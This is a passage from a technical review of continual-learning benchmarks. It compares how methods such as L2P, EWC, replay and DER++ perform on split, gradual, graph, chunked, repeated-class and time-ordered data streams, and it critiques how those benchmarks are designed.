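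L2P closes a much smaller share of the gap on CORe50 than on Split CIFAR-100, but it finishes closer to joint training on CORe50 (3.8 points below, compared with 7.0). The share depends on EWC's result as well as L2P's, so reporting both the share and the distance to joint training is useful.

L2P's rank against the methods that store pictures also changes. It matches the best of them on Split CIFAR-100 and beats all three that ran on the Gaussian stream, but trails four of the five on CORe50. Someone choosing a method for a robot that meets the same objects in new rooms might therefore prefer plain replay, but would still choose L2P if they could not store pictures.

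### From the split stream to the gradual one

The two CIFAR-100 columns are the most informative pair because they use the same pictures. GDumb scores 81.67% in both because it ignores the order of the stream. The standard deviations are also identical, so Wang and colleagues probably ran it once and reported the result twice. The same is true of joint training.

The other methods all score higher on the gradual stream. Experience replay gains 0.1 points, DER++ 1.3, L2P 4.5 and EWC 16.0. No method in Wang and colleagues' results does worse there, although they say researchers usually consider the setting without boundaries harder. They suggest that smooth transitions help L2P consolidate what it learns in its prompts, but they do not test this.

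The pattern of gains suggests that mixing classes helps EWC and L2P more than replay methods because EWC and L2P can compare only the classes that appear together in the stream. Replay methods can already compare old and new classes through their stored pictures.

Several other differences between the two experiments make this uncertain:

- **Passes over the data.** The methods made five passes over each task of Split CIFAR-100 and a single pass over the Gaussian stream. Less training could lower the Gaussian scores, but it could also reduce forgetting, as it did on Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rotated digits.
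- **The version of EWC.** The standard version estimates the importance of each parameter at the end of a task. For the Gaussian stream, Wang and colleagues used an online version, so part of EWC's 16-point gain may come from the change of method.
- **The reference.** Both columns use the same joint-training score, although the methods on the Gaussian stream had only a single pass.
- **The set of methods.** LwF and two of the replay methods need boundaries to save copies of the network, so Wang and colleagues left them out of the Gaussian test.

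The metrics also differ. Results are given as average accuracy over tasks for Split CIFAR-100 and as plain test accuracy for the Gaussian stream, but these are the same number because each of the ten tasks has 1,000 test pictures. Only the CORe50 score measures something different, which is accuracy on unseen sessions.

The lack of a fine-tuning score on the Gaussian stream is a bigger problem, because EWC's 63% might be no better than the score of a network without any protection. This happened to synaptic intelligence, which also penalizes changes to important parameters, in the gradual version of the digit test by van de Ven and colleagues. Its score rose from 21% with sharp boundaries to 43% with gradual transitions. The unprotected network improved just as much because the stream had become easier, so synaptic intelligence added nothing.

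### An ensemble that did worse on the gradual stream

Shanahan and colleagues got the opposite result in the paper that introduced the Gaussian CIFAR-100 stream. They tested their own method, an ensemble of 1,024 small classifiers on top of a frozen pre-trained encoder. Each classifier has a fixed random key, and the 32 whose keys best match a picture's features decide its label together. The table compares the final accuracy, in percent, of the ensemble and a single ordinary classifier on the same encoder.

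| | Ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Single classifier, CIFAR-10 | Ensemble, CIFAR-100 | Single classifier, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split, two or five classes per task | 79.0 | 23.2 | 55.3 | 3.8 |
| Split, one class per task | 78.3 | 10.6 | 54.1 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian schedule | 50.1 | 11.4 | 39.0 | 6.9 |
| Random order | 77.5 | 83.4 | 48.0 | 46.4 |

The ensemble scores lower on the Gaussian streams than on the split streams, by 29 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. It also scores higher on the split streams than on data in random order, so its random-order score is not an upper limit for this method.

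The single classifier behaves more conventionally, scoring close to what it would get by recognizing only the classes still in the stream at the end. Those are one or two of the ten classes on the CIFAR-10 splits, and at most five of the hundred on the first CIFAR-100 split. The Gaussian CIFAR-10 stream usually contains one class at a time, and the classifier scores 11.4%, close to its score on single-class tasks. It scores 6.9% on the Gaussian CIFAR-100 stream, which still has six or seven classes at the end. For this classifier, the Gaussian schedule is harder than the split on CIFAR-10 and easier on CIFAR-100.

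### Why the ensemble might need balanced classes

Shanahan and colleagues observe that the Gaussian schedule is harder for their method but do not investigate why. Their other results rule out several explanations.

The lack of boundaries cannot be the cause of the drop in accuracy, because the ensemble never uses them. The number of classes in the stream at once cannot be the cause either, because the ensemble does almost as well with one class per task as with several. The choice of encoder doesn't explain the drop, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 still falls from 77.7% to 46.0% with a different one. An ensemble of only 128 classifiers falls by a similar amount, from 64.6% to 35.9%.

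The misprinted schedule formula is not the cause, because it would have made the stream resemble randomly ordered data, and the ensemble should then have scored about 77% on CIFAR-10.

Forgetting explains only a small part of the drop on CIFAR-100. Final accuracy is 15 points lower on the Gaussian stream than with one class per task, but generalised forgetting is only about 2 points higher (14.6 against 12.4). The ensemble's best accuracy on each class, averaged over classes, was also lower on the Gaussian stream, at 53.6% against 66.5%. This average is the sum of final accuracy and generalised forgetting.

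The most likely explanation is that the classes get unequal amounts of training. In ordinary training, the $p_i$ term in the gradient lets each picture of a leopard push down the weights for "lion". Shanahan and colleagues use an error function without that term:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = -\,\mathbb{1}[i=y]\; s\; \phi(x)$$

where $s$ is a positive factor. Only pictures of lions can now change the lion weights, so later classes cannot push them down. The disadvantage is that training on lions also tends to raise the lion score for pictures of other animals, and no later picture corrects this. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a class's score rises faster on its own pictures than on others as long as the data is "roughly class-balanced".

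The split streams meet this condition almost exactly. The ensemble's training rule also uses only the sign of each gradient, so each batch moves the weights by a fixed step. How far a class's weights move therefore depends mainly on how many batches contain that class. On CIFAR-10, every class appears in 200 batches when each task has two classes, and in 100 when each task has one.

On the Gaussian schedule, this number depends on chance. If the draws are independent, the number of five-batch micro-tasks that contain a given class has mean and standard deviation

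$$\frac{50\sqrt{2\pi}}{5} \approx 25, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{50\sqrt{2\pi} - 50\sqrt{\pi}}{5}} \approx 2.7$$

A typical class therefore appears in about 125 batches, give or take 14, and differences of 10 to 20% between classes are common. If the last class peaks at the end of training, half its curve is cut off and it appears in only about 63 batches. Classes with more training would then tend to have higher scores for every picture, including pictures of other classes.

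The variation between runs fits this explanation. Each run uses different random draws, which could add to the large spread in the ensemble's scores on the Gaussian CIFAR-10 stream. On CIFAR-100, where the effect of the draws averages out over more classes, the standard deviation is only 1.4 points.

This is still an inference, because Shanahan and colleagues do not report how often each class appeared, and it is unclear whether differences of this size could lower accuracy by 29 points. A direct test would keep the Gaussian curves but give every class the same number of batches. If accuracy returned to nearly 79%, imbalance would be the cause.

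The same reasoning could explain why L2P benefits from the Gaussian stream. L2P trains with the ordinary error function, which compares classes, so it can learn from the dozen classes that the stream mixes together, and the $p_i$ term lowers a class's score when it gets too high. The ensemble's error function doesn't compare classes, so the ensemble is exposed to the uneven class counts without benefiting from the mixing. The two papers also use different splits. Wang and colleagues put ten random classes in each task, while Shanahan and colleagues put five related ones. Whether a gradual stream is easier or harder than a split one therefore depends on the method and the split.

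### The same photographs with a different question

In these comparisons the pictures, the order and the amount of training often change together. Van de Ven and colleagues avoided this by keeping the stream fixed and changing only what the network must predict. They did this with the digit test described earlier and with Split CIFAR-100, a stream of ten tasks with ten classes each. For Split CIFAR-100, the network's lower layers are pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and frozen, and replay stores 100 pictures per class. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the share of the gap between fine-tuning and joint training that each method closes in brackets.

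| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 (86%) | 21.7 (11%) | 8.2 (1%) |
| LwF | 78.6 (99%) | 29.5 (39%) | 25.6 (42%) |
| Experience replay | 76.4 (86%) | 39.0 (72%) | 37.6 (71%) |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

EWC and replay performed equally well in the task-incremental scenario, but replay did far better when the network had to choose among all 100 classes. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that EWC can preserve what the network learned about each task but doesn't combine that knowledge across tasks, so it can't compare classes that never appear together. Replay was the only strategy that was among the best in all three scenarios, on both digits and photographs.

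The result depends on more than the scenario. In the class-incremental scenario, LwF closes 42% of the gap on these photographs but only 3% on the digits. The two experiments differ in the source data, the pre-training and the number of classes per task, any of which could explain the difference.

The domain-incremental scores also come from a test that has little in common with CORe50. To make CIFAR-100 domain-incremental, the experimenters reuse ten labels in every task, so a label might cover lions in one task and buses in the next. The network has to learn ten arbitrary groups of unrelated things, which is why even joint training reaches only 47% with ten possible answers. In CORe50, a cup remains the same cup in every session. Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge that split photo collections are less realistic in this scenario. A method's domain-incremental score on such a collection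 is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a change of room or lighting.

### Methods outside the setting they were built for

Park, Lee and Park (2024) ran the reverse experiment in *Versatile Incremental Learning*, dividing the same pictures in different ways. They used CORe50, DomainNet and a collection of digits from four sources, all of which vary in both class and recording conditions, and ran each method on a class-incremental, a domain-incremental and a mixed version of each dataset.

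In the mixed version of CORe50, each of the 40 tasks contains ten objects from one session. The tasks arrive in random order, so the next one may bring new objects, new surroundings or both, and the method isn't given that information. The table shows average accuracy in percent for five of the methods.

| | CORe50, class | CORe50, domain | CORe50, mixed | DomainNet, class | DomainNet, domain | DomainNet, mixed |
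|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 33.9 | 73.9 | 43.2 | 53.0 | 41.6 | 36.7 |
| L2P | 70.0 | 80.7 | 64.9 | 60.9 | 48.6 | 49.0 |
| S-Prompts | 68.3 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 50.8 | 35.9 |
| CODA-Prompt | 77.9 | 84.4 | 69.3 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 49.5 |
| ICON | 80.9 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 65.4 | 54.4 | 53.4 |

S-Prompts was designed for domain-incremental learning, and it has the best domain-incremental score on CORe50 among the earlier methods. On the mixed version, its score drops by almost 34 points and is lower than that of every other prompt method. On the class-incremental version of DomainNet, it scores 13 points below EWC, a much older method. CODA-Prompt, which Park and colleagues treat as a class-incremental method, scores higher than S-Prompts on both class-incremental tests but lower on both domain-incremental ones.

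Park and colleagues attribute the failures on mixed streams to the assumptions built into each kind of method. Class-incremental methods assume that a class will not return in a new setting. When it does, the new training overwrites its output weights. Domain-incremental methods assume that every task contains the same classes, so they learn little about distinguishing a class in one domain from a different class in another.

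ICON, the paper's own method, adds extra outputs for a class that looks very different in a new domain, and discourages updates that conflict with those from dissimilar earlier tasks. It leads in all six columns, but it was designed for the mixed test, which gives it an advantage. Its lead over CODA-Prompt on class-incremental DomainNet is only 0.2 points.

These results also help explain the narrow gap on CORe50. L2P beats EWC by 36 points in the class-incremental version of CORe50, 7 in the domain-incremental version and 22 in the mixed one. All three versions use the same videos, so most of the difference must come from how the experimenters divide them. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a lead of 37 points on Split CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on CORe50.

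Domain-incremental tests are not always easier than class-incremental ones. On DomainNet, four of the five methods in the table score lower on the domain-incremental version than on the class-incremental one. The large changes in style seem to outweigh the advantage of having every class in every task.

Park and colleagues report no joint-training scores, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between sequential fine-tuning and joint training each method closes. Their fine-tuning score is also questionable. On domain-incremental CORe50 it was 23.5%, 50 points below EWC, while on the CORe50 leaderboard the two methods are less than 3 points apart. A badly chosen learning rate could produce such a low score. Their EWC score looks more reliable, since 73.9% is close to the 74.8% that Wang and colleagues measured.

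The ranking of methods can change between kinds of test even without pre-training. In single-pass experiments with 5,000 stored pictures, Mai and colleagues found that GDumb beat the replay method MIR by about 4 points on Split CIFAR-100 but lost to it by about 23 points on the new-instances version of CORe50. They concluded that MIR is the more versatile method, which a class-incremental test alone would not have shown.

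### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often test one method on several kinds of stream, but the tests can't always be compared. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) uses seven datasets, including CIFAR-100, for its class-incremental tests and none of them for its domain-incremental tests. It also uses a different classifier design in each scenario. *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models* (2026) compares its method with EWC, iCaRL and others on class-incremental CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but with CaSSLe on domain-incremental DomainNet. The effects of the scenario and the images can't be separated in either paper. Because the second paper also changes the comparison methods, its results can't show whether the ranking of the older methods changes between scenarios.

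Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct check on L2P's Gaussian result in *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning*. They trained in a single pass on the Si-Blurry version of CIFAR-100, which mixes the tasks much less than a Gaussian stream does. Without stored pictures, EWC finished at 52.8% and L2P at 41.6%, whereas L2P had been ahead by 25 points on the Gaussian stream.

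This reversal is uncertain because L2P's standard deviation over five runs was 12.7 points, larger than the difference between the two methods. L2P also had the higher average accuracy over the stream, 57.1% compared with 49.5%. EWC trained the whole network, while L2P kept it frozen. Still, the drop from 88% to 42% for the same method on the same pictures shows that a high score on a Gaussian stream does not carry over to every stream with blurred boundaries.

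Kang and colleagues also avoided much of the loss by ignoring, during training, the outputs for all classes absent from the current batch, so that those classes' scores are no longer pushed down. Adding this step to DualPrompt reduced forgetting from 35.1 to 11.7 points. When they also trained the prompts on ImageNet before the stream began, final accuracy rose from 56.8% to 81.0%. Ignoring absent classes has a similar effect to the ensemble's error function, since in both cases a batch without lions cannot lower the lion score.

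The pre-training data also affects the gap between methods. When Kang and colleagues started from a network whose pre-training data did not overlap with CIFAR-100, EWC fell from 52.8% to 29.4% and DualPrompt from 56.8% to 42.7%. DualPrompt's lead over EWC grew from 4 points to 13 on the same stream and test.

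## Experiments that change one property of the data stream at a time

Split CIFAR-100, CORe50 and Gaussian streams differ in how abruptly the data changes, how many pieces it arrives in and whether old classes come back, among other things. So comparing a method's scores on the three can't show which difference matters. Several research groups have kept the source data fixed and varied one property of the stream, although changing one property often changes others.

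### Overlap between tasks

In the graph benchmark DRIFT, the width of the Gaussian schedule sets how much the tasks overlap. Sun and colleagues tried three widths on CoraFull, a network of research papers with 70 classes, using two classes per task. One task dominates nearly every batch at the narrowest width, while 92% of batches at the widest have no dominant task. The models trained in a single pass, and replay stored 100 papers, fewer than two per class.

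The table shows accuracy averaged over the stream (in percent) and generalised forgetting (in points). DMSG is a replay method that stores varied examples and generates additional ones.

| | Width 3 | Width 10 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model, accuracy | 10.6 | 16.2 | 21.9 |
| Replay, accuracy | 23.8 | 30.0 | 27.8 |
| DMSG, accuracy | 30.3 | 32.1 | 34.1 |
| Unprotected model, forgetting | 57.1 | 65.4 | 60.5 |
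| Replay, forgetting | 37.6 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| DMSG, forgetting | 29.6 | 33.2 | 37.6 |

The unprotected model gained more from overlap than the other two, so replay's lead over it fell from 13 points to 6. Sun and colleagues suggest that mixed batches act as a kind of replay but also weaken each task's training signal, which makes old knowledge harder to keep.

The accuracy figures don't show that the unprotected model remembers more, because wider curves can raise the average over the stream without better retention. The forgetting figures are ambiguous too, because higher peak accuracy raises them as much as lower final accuracy does. Final accuracy would settle the question, but the published results for these runs don't include it.

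On RomanEmpire, the network of words from a Wikipedia article, increasing the width from 20 to 120 batches instead reduced forgetting, from 36.3 to 8.0 points for the unprotected model and from 23.1 to 6.4 for replay. At the widest setting, the two had almost the same accuracy (49.1% and 48.6%). Sun and colleagues point to the structure of this network, in which linked words rarely share a class.

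However, the schedules also differ. At the widest settings, the overlap index is similar on both datasets (0.88 and 0.92), but each curve covers about five times as large a share of the stream on RomanEmpire, which has only nine tasks. So each RomanEmpire class stays in training longer, which leaves less time to forget it.

### Comparing leads with the same metric

DRIFT's main claim is that continual-learning methods lose much of their advantage when tasks blend. On Arxiv, a larger citation network, the best method led the unprotected model by 43.3 points under hard switches but by only 16.4 points under the Gaussian schedule.

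However, the first lead is measured in final accuracy and the second in accuracy averaged over the stream. That average includes tasks the model hasn't seen yet, so the change of metric alone could shrink the differences between methods.

The global-mixing experiments avoid this problem because they measure final accuracy, as the hard-switch experiments do. On Arxiv, the best method led by 12.3 points when 10% of each task's data was spread over the stream and by 5.5 points when 30% was. With 30% mixing, the best method reached only 28.1% and joint training reached 71.6%, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the smaller lead.

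The pattern is less consistent across datasets. The table gives final accuracy in percent for the unprotected model and plain replay. Reddit is a network of posts in which two posts are linked if the same user commented on both.

| | Unprotected, 10% mixed | Replay, 10% mixed | Unprotected, 30% mixed | Replay, 30% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 11.5 | 22.0 | 22.6 | 28.1 |
| CoraFull | 7.2 | 34.6 | 14.4 | 49.0 |
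| Reddit | 52.8 | 55.2 | 79.1 | 74.0 |
| RomanEmpire | 18.2 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 39.0 |

With more mixing between tasks, replay's lead shrank on Arxiv and RomanEmpire and turned negative on Reddit, but it grew from 27 to 35 points on CoraFull. Mixing therefore doesn't always make protection against forgetting less useful.

The step from hard switches to 10% mixing is harder to interpret. On RomanEmpire, the unprotected model finished at 49.4% under hard switches but at 18.2% with 10% mixing, even though the mixed stream still included old classes. It is hard to see why including them would lower the result, so the two sets of runs may differ in something besides the mixing.

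### Why a boundary detector failed

One of the methods in DRIFT, MAS\*, detects task boundaries from the data. Like EWC, it estimates which parameters are important and penalises changes to them. It updates these estimates when the training loss, which is the error on each incoming batch, suddenly jumps.

This works with hard switches because the first batch of a new task contains only classes the network has never seen. If every batch contains some items from other tasks, the loss may never jump clearly, and the updates come at the wrong time or not at all.

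On Arxiv, MAS\* finished at 55.5% under hard switches and 41.7% when tasks mixed only within five batches of each boundary. With 30% global mixing it scored 22.5%, compared with 22.6% for the unprotected model. The 41.7% result suggests that MAS\* can tolerate some mixing as long as the loss still jumps. In a Gaussian experiment with another type of graph network, MAS\* and the unprotected model had identical accuracy, forgetting and standard deviations on both Arxiv and CoraFull, as one would expect if the detector never triggered.

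The detector doesn't always fail under a Gaussian schedule, though. Sun and colleagues write that MAS\* dropped to 23.1% on Arxiv under this schedule, but their table lists 38.4%, the highest of any method. If the table is right, the best method's lead is also about 20 points instead of 16.4.

### Abrupt changes and the ability to learn

Besides forgetting, abrupt change can cause loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning new tasks. Liu and Mou (2026) studied this problem in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* In one of their tests, a network learns random labels for pictures of handwritten digits, and each new task gives the same pictures new random labels. With abrupt changes, a small network's training accuracy fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks.

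Liu and Mou then made the transitions gradual by moving each label in steps from the old answer to an even spread over all possible answers, and from there to the new answer. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 steps per transition and declined with two, though less than with an abrupt change. They found the same pattern in a text cipher when they replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time, which is closer to what a gradual-shift test does.

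These experiments measure how well a network learns new tasks, and a network that learns them all easily may still forget the old ones. Under abrupt changes, accuracy dropped noticeably only after about 20 tasks on the digits and 12 on the cipher, so loss of plasticity probably matters little in a benchmark with ten tasks. It could lower scores on much longer streams, where it would be easy to mistake for forgetting.

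Abrupt switches can also cause a stability gap, a temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks just after a new one begins. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes this from final forgetting, because the network may later recover some of the lost accuracy. A benchmark that tests only at the end of each task misses the drop, which would matter to anyone using the model at the time.

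### Dividing the data without changing its distribution

A network that learns from a stream has two disadvantages compared with joint training. The distribution changes, and the network sees only one piece of the data at a time. *Chunking* (Lee and Storkey, 2023) isolates the second by dividing a dataset into pieces that each contain an equal number of random pictures from every class, so the distribution stays the same. The network trains on one piece after another without going back.

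They tested DER++ on CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored pictures. Joint training reached 73.72%. Ten balanced pieces gave 63.35%, and an ordinary class-incremental split into ten tasks gave 53.00%. The share of the total loss that comes from division alone is

$$\frac{73.72 - 63.35}{73.72 - 53.00} \approx 0.50$$

On Tiny ImageNet the share was 47%.

The share of the loss that comes from dividing the data depends on the method, however, because DER++ already prevents much of the forgetting that the changing classes would cause. An unprotected network that recognises only the last ten classes of Split CIFAR-100 scores at most 10%. Lee and Storkey found that plain training does about as well as DER++ on balanced pieces, so dividing the data would account for only about a sixth of that network's loss.

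Continual-learning methods did almost nothing to prevent the loss of accuracy caused by dividing the data into pieces, scoring about the same as plain training across a range of piece sizes. With pieces of 1,000 images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to around 45%. Replay helped only when the pieces were very small, because its 500 stored images then made up a large part of the available data.

Lee and Storkey also checked whether the network was failing to learn each piece. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures of the current piece, but soon after it moved to the next piece, its accuracy on those pictures dropped to the level of its test accuracy. They conclude that forgetting occurs even when the distribution doesn't change. They also observed the stability gap in this setting, so new classes aren't its only cause.

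Benchmarks usually measure a different kind of forgetting. Here, the network lost information about particular training pictures while its accuracy on test pictures kept rising. The standard formula for forgetting uses test pictures, so it would give a value near zero.

A simple remedy recovered some of the loss. Lee and Storkey saved the network's parameters $\theta_t$ after each piece and used their average for testing:

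$$\bar{\theta}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\theta_t$$

Training continued from the latest parameters as usual. With the smallest pieces, the averaged network scored 8.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 11.7 points higher on Tiny ImageNet. Averaging also helped in most class-incremental tests, raising experience replay's score on Split CIFAR-100 with 100 stored images from 11.8% to 24.2%. A higher class-incremental score can therefore come from a technique that also helps when the distribution doesn't change.

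### Moving the task boundaries

In their traffic-forecasting experiment, Filat and colleagues kept the stream in its original order and changed only the length of the tasks. This changed the measures of forgetting and also which method had the lowest error. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| | 9-day tasks | 30-day tasks | 44-day tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 |
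| LwF | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 |

Of the four methods, EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. The differences between methods are small in the first two columns, so the ranking there may not be reliable. In the last column, EWC and LwF have errors more than 10% lower than the other two. Errors can't be compared across columns, because moving the task boundaries also changes the test data and the scale of the errors.

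Korte and colleagues predict that if a method's updates don't depend on the task boundaries, moving the boundaries should change forgetting and transfer but not accuracy. This prediction would apply to fine-tuning in a single pass, but in Filat and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning goes through each task repeatedly until the validation error stops falling, so the boundaries determine which data it repeats together.

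Filat and colleagues also moved individual boundaries by up to a day and measured, without training a model, how much the differences between tasks changed. They changed twice as much with 9-day tasks as with 44-day tasks (0.12 compared with 0.06). Filat and colleagues conclude that short tasks make a benchmark more fragile. But consecutive 9-day tasks also differed more to begin with, by 0.15 on average compared with 0.06 for 44-day tasks, so the short tasks were no more sensitive relative to those initial differences.

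### Order and distance

Korte and colleagues have more control over the stream because they generate it with a network. They train a "student" network to imitate this "teacher" as the teacher's parameters move slowly along a path, then test the student on the whole path. Every version of the experiment uses 10,000 training examples in total.

Besides dividing the path more finely, Korte and colleagues changed the order of the tasks in the 50-task version. Reversing the order reversed the profile of the student's error along the path. When they shuffled the tasks, position on the path no longer predicted how much the student retained. Retention therefore depends on a task's similarity to the most recent tasks as well as on its age.

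Making the teacher move further raised the student's final error on all the tasks. Part of this increase is unavoidable. The input distribution stays the same, but the correct output for a given input changes as the teacher moves. The student's input doesn't indicate where on the path an example comes from, so no student could match the whole path, even with joint training. The further the teacher moves, the more the correct outputs conflict. A joint-training score would show how much of the error comes from these conflicts, but the experiments don't include one.

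In another version, Korte and colleagues let only one layer of the teacher change. Changes in the output layer led to more forgetting than changes in earlier layers. They link this to the difference between changes in labels and changes in inputs, which might suggest that label shifts are harder than appearance shifts. However, moving two layers by the same amount may not change the teacher's outputs equally. All the versions also change the correct answers, which CORe50 and Split CIFAR-100 do not do.

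*MedCL-Bench* (2026) finds that task order can also affect a method's stability on more realistic data, using the same biomedical tasks in four orders. Replay and methods that reserve parameters for each task generally had smaller drops at task switches than fine-tuning and EWC. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) examines orders in which the next task is always far from what the model currently does. These beat random orders at every strength of regularization in one set of experiments, so large jumps between consecutive tasks are not always harmful.

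What is grouped together can have an even larger effect. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025), fine-tuning caused a lot of forgetting when flight data was divided by groups of airlines. On streams divided by time, average forgetting was close to zero with or without replay.

### Classes that come back

A standard class-incremental test never shows a class again after its task ends. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues, 2021) proposed dropping this restriction. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (Hemati, Cossu and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a generator that varies the amount of repetition with a single setting, the number of classes per task.

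For example, an experiment can divide ten classes of digits among five tasks. With two classes per task, no class repeats, as in an ordinary split. With four, each class appears in two tasks, with half its pictures in each. With ten, every task contains every class. Each picture appears only once in all three cases, so the total number of pictures stays the same.

In the last case, which Hemati and colleagues call domain-incremental, the tasks contain different random samples of pictures from the same classes, as in Lee and Storkey's balanced pieces. The conditions don't change between tasks as they do between CORe50 sessions, so the experiment ranges from an extreme label shift to no shift.

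Replay's advantage over the other methods shrank as repetition increased, although most of them needed a lot of repetition to catch up. LwF benefited consistently, and on Tiny ImageNet it eventually overtook replay without storing any images.

A second generator produces much longer streams. In one experiment with 500 tasks, once a class had appeared, it had a 20% chance of appearing in each later task. Early on, the unprotected network's accuracy on a class dropped to zero as soon as the class was absent. Later, the network retained more and more of its accuracy between appearances. Replay's lead over the unprotected network shrank from about 25 points after 100 tasks to 7 after 500.

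Part of this improvement may come from additional training on the same pictures, because the generator draws repeatedly from a fixed dataset and a typical class appears in roughly 80 tasks. Once every class has appeared, about 20 are present at a time, so the network can also compare many classes directly. The result shows that returning data can provide much of the benefit of replay, but it doesn't show how few returns would be enough.

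Repetition also creates a problem that average accuracy can hide. Hemati and colleagues made 30% of the CIFAR-100 classes rare. Each rare class had a 10% chance of returning in each task, while the other classes returned every time. The table compares final accuracy (%) on all classes with final accuracy on the classes missing from the last task, all of which are rare.

| | All classes | Missing classes |
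|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 49.0 | 7.3 |
| Replay, random sample of the stream | 51.1 | 16.7 |
| Replay, equal storage for each class | 55.3 | 34.5 |
| Replay, more storage for rare classes | 57.8 | 44.7 |

Fine-tuning is less than nine points behind the best method overall, but it forgets nearly all of the rare classes that are absent at the end of the stream. Replay is most useful here for classes that the stream rarely repeats.

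How much repetition helps also depends on which parts of the network are learning. In *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, Hayes and Kanan (2019) presented the same CORe50 frames in four orders, with the ten object categories as classes. They started with pre-trained networks and trained them on one frame at a time, in a single pass. Each score is accuracy relative to joint training, averaged over the stream, so 1 means equal to joint training. SLDA freezes the encoder and updates the average features of each class and a shared measure of how the features vary.

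| | All frames shuffled | Video by video, classes return | Class by class, frames shuffled | Class by class, video by video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.923 | 0.287 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
| Fine-tuning the output layer | 0.975 | 0.916 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| SLDA | 0.976 | 0.963 | 0.958 | 0.959 |

When each class appears only once, fine-tuning fails whether it trains only the output layer or the whole network, and shuffling the frames within a class makes no difference. When classes return, training only the output layer works well, even if the frames arrive in video order. Training the whole network in that order fails even though the classes return, probably because the many similar frames in a row distort its features before the next class returns.

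SLDA does well in all four orders because its features are fixed. A replay method can also handle all four. *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2019) reports results at most 2.2% below joint training on them.

Later work has looked for methods that use returning classes to improve learning. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) describes a competition in which the most effective entries combined several similar modules, each trained on a different but overlapping set of classes. *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025) also uses an ensemble, and uses a version of CIFAR with repeated classes to test methods that store no images. Repetition doesn't automatically produce steady improvement. In *NeuMoSync* (2026), one task returned every three tasks, and none of the comparison methods lost accuracy on it, but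 they gained little from each return.

### Reading a score from each kind of test

Part of the gap between a class-incremental score and the joint-training score comes from dividing the data. Experimenters could measure this part by training the same method on an equal number of pieces balanced across classes. Without that comparison, a method that only learns better from small pieces appears to handle new classes better. Class-incremental scores also come from streams in which old classes never return, so a large lead for replay may shrink on streams where they do.

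In CORe50's new-instances test, every class returns in every session, and splitting the data into sessions may explain much of the remaining gap. Fine-tuning finished about ten points below cumulative training on the CORe50 leaderboard, and DER++ lost about ten points on CIFAR-100 when Lee and Storkey split the data into balanced pieces. This similarity is only a hint, because the datasets and networks differ. A direct test would distribute the frames from all eight training sessions randomly over eight tasks. If the gap stayed the same, the changes in background and lighting would not be causing it. Results should also state the order of frames within a session, because a network that fails when the frames are in order can score well when they are shuffled.

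More overlap increased replay's forgetting on CoraFull and reduced it on RomanEmpire, so a gradual-shift score at one overlap width is a poor guide to scores at other widths. Reporting final accuracy at several widths, for both the method and a model with no protection against forgetting, would separate the method's effect on accuracy from the stream's.

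## Data streams in their original time order

In all of these experiments, the experimenter decided how the data would change. A time-stamped stream keeps examples in the order people produced them, so the experimenter chooses only the source and the test. The two best-known image streams, CLEAR and CLOC, come from YFCC100M, a public collection of about 100 million photos and videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014.

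### CLEAR: eleven classes over ten years

CLEAR contains 7.8 million random images from this collection, sorted by upload date and split into 11 buckets of about 700,000 images. Each bucket covers about a year on average, but the buckets don't match calendar years because they are all the same size. The first bucket has no labels and is only for pre-training. The other ten each have 300 labelled images for each of 11 classes, or 33,000 labelled images across the ten buckets. The classes are computers, cameras, buses, sweaters, dresses, racing, hockey, cosplay, baseball, soccer and a "background" class for everything else.

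CLIP selected images for each class by ranking those in each bucket according to how well they matched it. Crowd workers then removed the wrong ones, about 20% of the selection.

CLEAR's creators chose its ten named classes because they change over time, as computers and fashions do, so the results may not apply to slower-changing classes such as dogs. They also included the same number of images of each class in every bucket, so the benchmark tests changes in appearance but not label shift.

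*The CLEAR Benchmark* scores methods in two ways. The usual one holds back 30% of each bucket for testing. The other, the streaming protocol, tests a model on the next bucket before training on it, because a deployed model always works on data newer than its training data. The score is the average of the cells just to the right of the diagonal in the accuracy matrix:

$$\text{Next-bucket accuracy} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} R_{i,i+1}$$

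where $N$ is the number of buckets. Every labelled image can then serve first for testing and later for training. However, no unseen images from old buckets remain, so the streaming protocol can't measure forgetting.

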